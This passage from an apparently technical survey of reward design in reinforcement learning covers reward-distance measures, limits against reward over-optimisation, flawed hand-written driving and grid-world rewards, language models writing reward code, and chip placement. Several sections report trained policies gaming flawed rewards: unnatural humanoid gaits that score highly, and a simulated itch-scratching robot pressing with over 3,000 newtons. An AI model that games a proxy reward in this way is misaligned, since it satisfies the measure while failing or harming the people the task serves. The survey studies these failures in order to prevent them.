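*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that also account for which state each action leads to. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it bounds worst-case regret from both above and below. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated arm with continuous movements, however, sampling noise gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.90 instead of 0.

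Each STARC distance applies to one environment, so engineers must recalculate it if the environment changes, for example if a wall moves. All these measures also require a true reward for comparison, and one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without one, engineers can still check whether rewards learned by different methods agree.

### Fresh labels and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to label what the policy now does and retrain the reward network. VICE and the questions about high-scoring images both work this way. Positive-unlabelled learning reduces the harm when some of the policy's behaviour is already correct. Wiliński and colleagues saw answers grow longer with a frozen discriminator, and retraining it on the model's latest answers prevented most of that growth.

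Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward network for each, would add βd log k to the true reward. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction. Retraining requires labels and computation, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned graders in R1's reasoning training.

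An ensemble is a group of reward networks trained separately on the same task. The policy's reward can be the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If two classifiers each misclassified 1% of failures as successes, and their errors were independent, both would misclassify the same failure only once in 10,000 failures. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation of rewards learned from comparisons.

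Networks with similar training data are likely to share mistakes, though. Robometer and RoboReward came from different research teams, yet both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Taking the lower of their two scores would probably not have prevented the failure.

### Limits on how far the policy may move

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from a known base policy. This keeps it near states where the reward network is accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved how much protection such a limit can give. Suppose the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r on the base policy's behaviour. Then

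true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward. The χ² divergence is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a learned gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

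The theorem requires the new policy to stay within behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. It doesn't correct the reward or guarantee that any improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on simulated tasks with flawed hand-written rewards. The theorem applies equally to hand-written and learned rewards. The table shows the true reward for three of these tasks.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose control (thousands) |
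|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, χ² limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a limit, the policies became far worse than the base policy. The χ² limit achieved over 80% of the possible improvement for traffic and glucose but only 11% for the pandemic. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the true reward, which would be unknown in practice, to choose the strength of each limit.

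For glucose control, limiting only the actions did not help. Each slightly smaller insulin dose looks almost normal, but together the doses take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting the states the policy reaches prevents this.

A KL limit can also fail if the reward occasionally has enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a policy can then raise its average reward by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives a certain answer once in a trillion times, and that answer gets a false reward of a million. A policy that gives it once in 100,000 times gains about 10 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.00015. It otherwise behaves as before, so the true reward doesn't improve.

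The two language reward models they examined showed no clear sign of such extreme values. A success classifier that outputs a probability can't have them, because its reward never exceeds 1. But it can still produce ordinary false successes, like the badly placed memory card.

### Early stopping

Engineers can also stop training before the true reward falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't increase the true reward at any given distance from the original policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a safe stopping point from an assumed limit on how much the learned and true rewards differ. This method may stop training while the true reward is still rising.

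Engineers can't tell from the learned reward alone when to stop training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with three definitions of a correct answer that all produce the same training record. Engineers therefore need a separate measure of success, such as a person's regular checks of a sample of attempts. The person must also look for particular kinds of failure, since the robot with the drawers opened the right one more often as training went on, but its wrong-drawer failures also increased. They had already increased by the first checkpoint, so stopping earlier would have reduced them but not prevented them.

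## How hand-written rewards are designed, fail and succeed

A hand-written reward has no training data, so it has no gaps in coverage, but its designer can leave out something important or give it the wrong weight. Most are weighted sums, like the sum of travel time and penalties that Google Maps used. The designer chooses a few terms that a program can measure, guesses a weight for each, trains a policy, watches how it behaves, and changes a weight or adds a term.

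### A driving reward with three terms

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a self-driving car with terms for progress, comfort and collisions:

reward = (distance driven, in units of 100 m) − 0.5 × (seconds of hard braking or skidding) − C × (number of collisions)

One night the roads are icy, and the car can either stay parked or set out on a 10 km trip. If it arrives, it will have skidded for 40 seconds. If it crashes, it crashes halfway, after 20 seconds of skidding. The table shows the totals for two values of the collision weight C.

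| Outcome | Progress | Comfort | Total if C = 30 | Total if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives | 100 | −20 | 80 | 80 |
| Crashes halfway | 50 | −10 | 10 | −60 |

With C = 30, even a certain crash earns more than staying parked. The designer notices that the car drives into things and raises C to 100. A crash now costs more than it earns, but the trip is still worth taking if the probability of a crash, p, is low enough. The break-even point is where the expected total equals the 0 for staying parked:

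(1 − p) × 80 + p × (−60) = 0, so p = 80/140 = 0.57

The car should therefore set out unless its chance of crashing exceeds 57%, which is about one crash every 12.5 km. C would have to be about 8 million for the reward to rule out trips with more than one crash per million kilometres.

Such a large penalty can make learning harder. The car crashes often early in training, so the policy may learn never to move. Designers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by gradually raising the penalty to its full value.

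### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of calculation to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a drive that crashes halfway with staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

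The other two passed this test, but their break-even points were still very lenient. Even the strictest of the nine rewards broke even at a crash rate 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. It shows which outcomes the rewards favoured but doesn't measure how often the trained cars crashed.

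Knox and colleagues found that the rewards in 13 of the 19 papers also included guidance on how to drive, such as terms for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping can give guidance without changing the best policy. Eight of the 13 papers were examined in detail, and none of the eight separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

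All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error probably removes the most obvious failures, since a designer who sees the car circling to collect progress points will change the formula. It is less likely to reveal a break-even point that is far too high, because a short simulation seldom includes the rare situations where this error matters.

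### Experts and the hungry agent

In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a very simple task.

An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

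With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right best policy. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. A typical mistake was to rank the four conditions from worst to best. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent there earns 0.3 whenever it is hungry but not thirsty. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again. If it becomes thirsty first, it loses 1 for each step back to the water. The learner maximises the sum of the rewards, but only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

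Every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants still added guidance.

Trial and error also fitted the rewards too closely to one learner. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward the participants had tried. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of these algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, while their final choice gave 1,031.

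In an earlier experiment without participants, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards for the same task by how well agents trained on them performed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. The learned cost for pouring almonds was similarly tied to one policy. Both findings about written rewards come from a single toy task. Real projects allow much more than an hour, but real tasks also have many more terms to get wrong.

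### Where written rewards work well

The cracked plate in the dish-rack experiment showed what happens when a formula has no term for force. But a designer who sees such a mistake can often correct it in one line. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated humanoid that had to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso instead. The reward had separate terms for touching the package and for moving it forwards, and the second outweighed the first. The correction was to multiply the forward term by

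min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left hand's contact score is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0, the robot now gets no reward for moving the package. With a reward network, the same correction would require new labelled examples and retraining, and might also change the reward for other behaviour.

Written rewards are also fast to compute, so they add very little to training time. For their table-top tasks, Lee and colleagues trained each policy for 50 million steps in 2,048 parallel copies of a simulator. A reward network that took 10 milliseconds per step and processed one step at a time would add almost six days to each training run.

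Hand-written rewards work particularly well in simulators, which provide the exact value of every position, speed and contact force. Lee and colleagues credit them with some of the best-known results in simulated training, including four-legged robots that cross rough terrain. The exact checkers for mathematics and programming are also hand-written rewards, and they work because a program can test the result directly.

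GT Sophy, Sony AI's driver for the racing game Gran Turismo, succeeds at a task with less clear-cut goals, because it has to win while respecting other cars and the edges of the track. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers refined its reward over a long period, and it has beaten top human players. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested it in four-lap races, starting last behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. It averaged 318 metres behind the leading car, compared with 549 metres for a player who regularly ranks in the top 5% worldwide.

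### Language models as reward designers

Eureka, a system from 2023, handed the trial and error to a language model. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and then works in rounds:

1. It writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. The computer trains a policy on each reward and measures how often it succeeds.
3. The model receives the best reward, with a record of how each term changed during training, and writes improved versions.

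In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated arm has to press a button. The eight rewards from one round all ran without errors, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%, which shows that one can tell little about how well a policy will perform from a reward formula that looks plausible.

Eureka bases its revisions on numbers alone, so it can't distinguish a package that the robot pushed to the target from one that it threw there. Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, adds a visual check. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and watches videos of each trained policy. It scores every subtask, describes what went wrong and then revises the reward. GPT-5 found the leaning humanoid this way and wrote the correction.

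The table compares the rewards on 12 table-top tasks and four humanoid tasks. Alignment is GPT-4.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the videos match the instruction.

| Reward | Table-top success | Table-top alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, from the benchmark | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

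Both systems did better than the human designers, but the conditions favoured them. They tried 20 to 40 rewards per task with the same learning algorithm that produced the final results, while the human designers' rewards were taken unchanged from the benchmark. This probably explains part of the gap, since Booth and colleagues' rankings depended strongly on the learning algorithm. The alignment ratings may also favour RDA, because another OpenAI model had guided its revisions.

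GT Sophy is a stronger opponent because its designers tuned its reward for the same learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a general instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, the computer trained policies on five of them, GPT-4.1 picked the best policy, and a person commented on it. Three of ten runs produced a driver that finished higher on average than GT Sophy without exceeding limits on collisions and time off the track.

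When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten runs stayed within those limits, and one beat GT Sophy. People therefore still contributed a good deal, though far less than the original designers. The system also produced drivers that race in reverse or drift around corners, without needing demonstrations.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six reward-writing methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Only REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of a single winner, was consistently better than the others. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback and keeping the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward.

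Policies with high benchmark scores often behaved strangely. In tasks where a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own hand-written reward. Two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. They also wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much. The language model had therefore optimised a badly designed reward. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

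Good rewards for the same task can look very different. Ma and colleagues found almost no relation between how closely a reward resembled GT Sophy's and how well the driver trained on it performed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* analyzed four reward-writing methods on 14 tasks and likewise found that a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward did not predict success. A designer who judges new rewards only by their similarity to a trusted reward may reject good ones.

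### Inferring reward code from demonstrations

All these systems start from a description of the task. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start from demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does, but their learned reward is a Python program rather than a neural network. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives expert demonstrations and writes a first set of reward programs.
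2. The computer scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from those of a random policy.
3. The language model receives a program and some of the states that it misjudged, and writes a corrected version. The computer keeps the programs with the best scores and repeats this step.
4. In some tasks, a policy trains on the best program. The states it visits then join the non-expert examples, and the search continues.

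The score is the negative of AIRL's discriminator loss, calculated with the program's output in place of the network's. The program has no adjustable weights to train by backpropagation, so the method improves it through trial, error and selection.

Sapora and colleagues tested the method on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. They designed three new tasks that the language model could not have seen in public code. The table gives the success rates of trained policies on some of the tasks, whose true reward only signals success.

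| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door in a given place | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

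GRACE sometimes did better than the true reward because its programs also gave guidance, such as a bonus that grows as the agent approaches its target. It did better than GAIL partly because its programs read a table with the type and colour of every object, while GAIL's discriminator had to learn from images. The weaker results on the new tasks suggest that the language model's prior knowledge also helped on the older ones.

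In simulated movement tasks, GRACE roughly matched or exceeded GAIL and AIRL on three of four robots. On the humanoid, it scored at most 5,921, while GAIL and AIRL both scored over 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble reading the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. They also expect code to work poorly on raw images, for which neural networks remain the better choice.

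Some of the programs are easy to check. One that rewards setting a phone timer gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits, and 100 once the digits match the request, even if the timer isn't running. Anyone who wants the timer to start can see the problem and fix it.

The program for a one-legged hopping robot is much less clear. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered state features, apparently because their values differed between the expert and the learner. A comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the line adds twice the negative value, so it is a penalty. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot still scored at least 95% as high as those trained on the true reward. People can find such mistakes in code, but only if they read it line by line.

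### What wirelength left out of chip design

Chip designers place large blocks, such as memory, before a program fills in the small components around them. Earlier reinforcement-learning methods mostly used estimated wirelength as the reward, because short wires are desirable and a program can calculate the estimate after every placement. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that this reward is why the resulting layouts are worse than experts' layouts.

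Experts also consider how data flows between blocks, leave room for wires, and avoid awkward gaps and notches. Much of this is hard to put into a formula, but finished layouts are plentiful. The researchers took 50 expert-assisted layouts of one chip and treated each as a demonstration with one step per block, assuming that the expert had placed the blocks one at a time in a fixed order.

EIM-D and EIM-P are two learned reward networks. EIM-D uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which a single network supplies both the policy and the reward. EIM-P is trained to score the expert's position for a block above a random legal one. The test of each reward was how often it ranked the expert's position above a set of random alternatives.

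| Chip | Random network | Wirelength | EIM-D | EIM-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superblue1, used in training | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| superblue18, new | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

The hand-written wirelength reward agreed with the expert only slightly more often than a random network did. It did better on another chip, ariane133, where it agreed 54% of the time. EIM-P fitted the training chip perfectly but did no better than chance on superblue18.

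The next table compares finished layouts of superblue1. Overflow measures how far the wiring exceeds the available space, and timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late. Lower values are better in every row.

| | Wirelength reward | EIM-D | EIM-P | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength after routing (m) | 139.4 | 121.5 | 132.8 | 108.5 |
| Horizontal overflow (%) | 4.61 | 0.17 | 5.01 | 0.28 |
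| Timing shortfall (100,000 ns) | 3.15 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

The policy rewarded for short wires produced the longest ones. Its reward measured only the estimated length of wires between large blocks, while the final length also depends on the small components and on detours around crowded areas. On ariane133 the policy did produce the shortest wires, 7.2 metres against the expert's 7.7, but its timing was worse than the expert's and worse than with either learned reward.

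On seven chips not used in training, EIM-D shortened the routed wires by an average of 9% and reduced horizontal overflow by 80% compared with the wirelength policy. Both policies had the same network design and training procedure, so the difference comes from the reward. EIM-D was less successful at reducing the worst timing violation, where another method that optimises wirelength ranked higher on average.

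Chen and colleagues did not test a hand-written reward that added terms for overflow and timing. Such a reward might close part of the gap, but researchers still don't know how the many factors in a layout combine to determine a chip's final performance.
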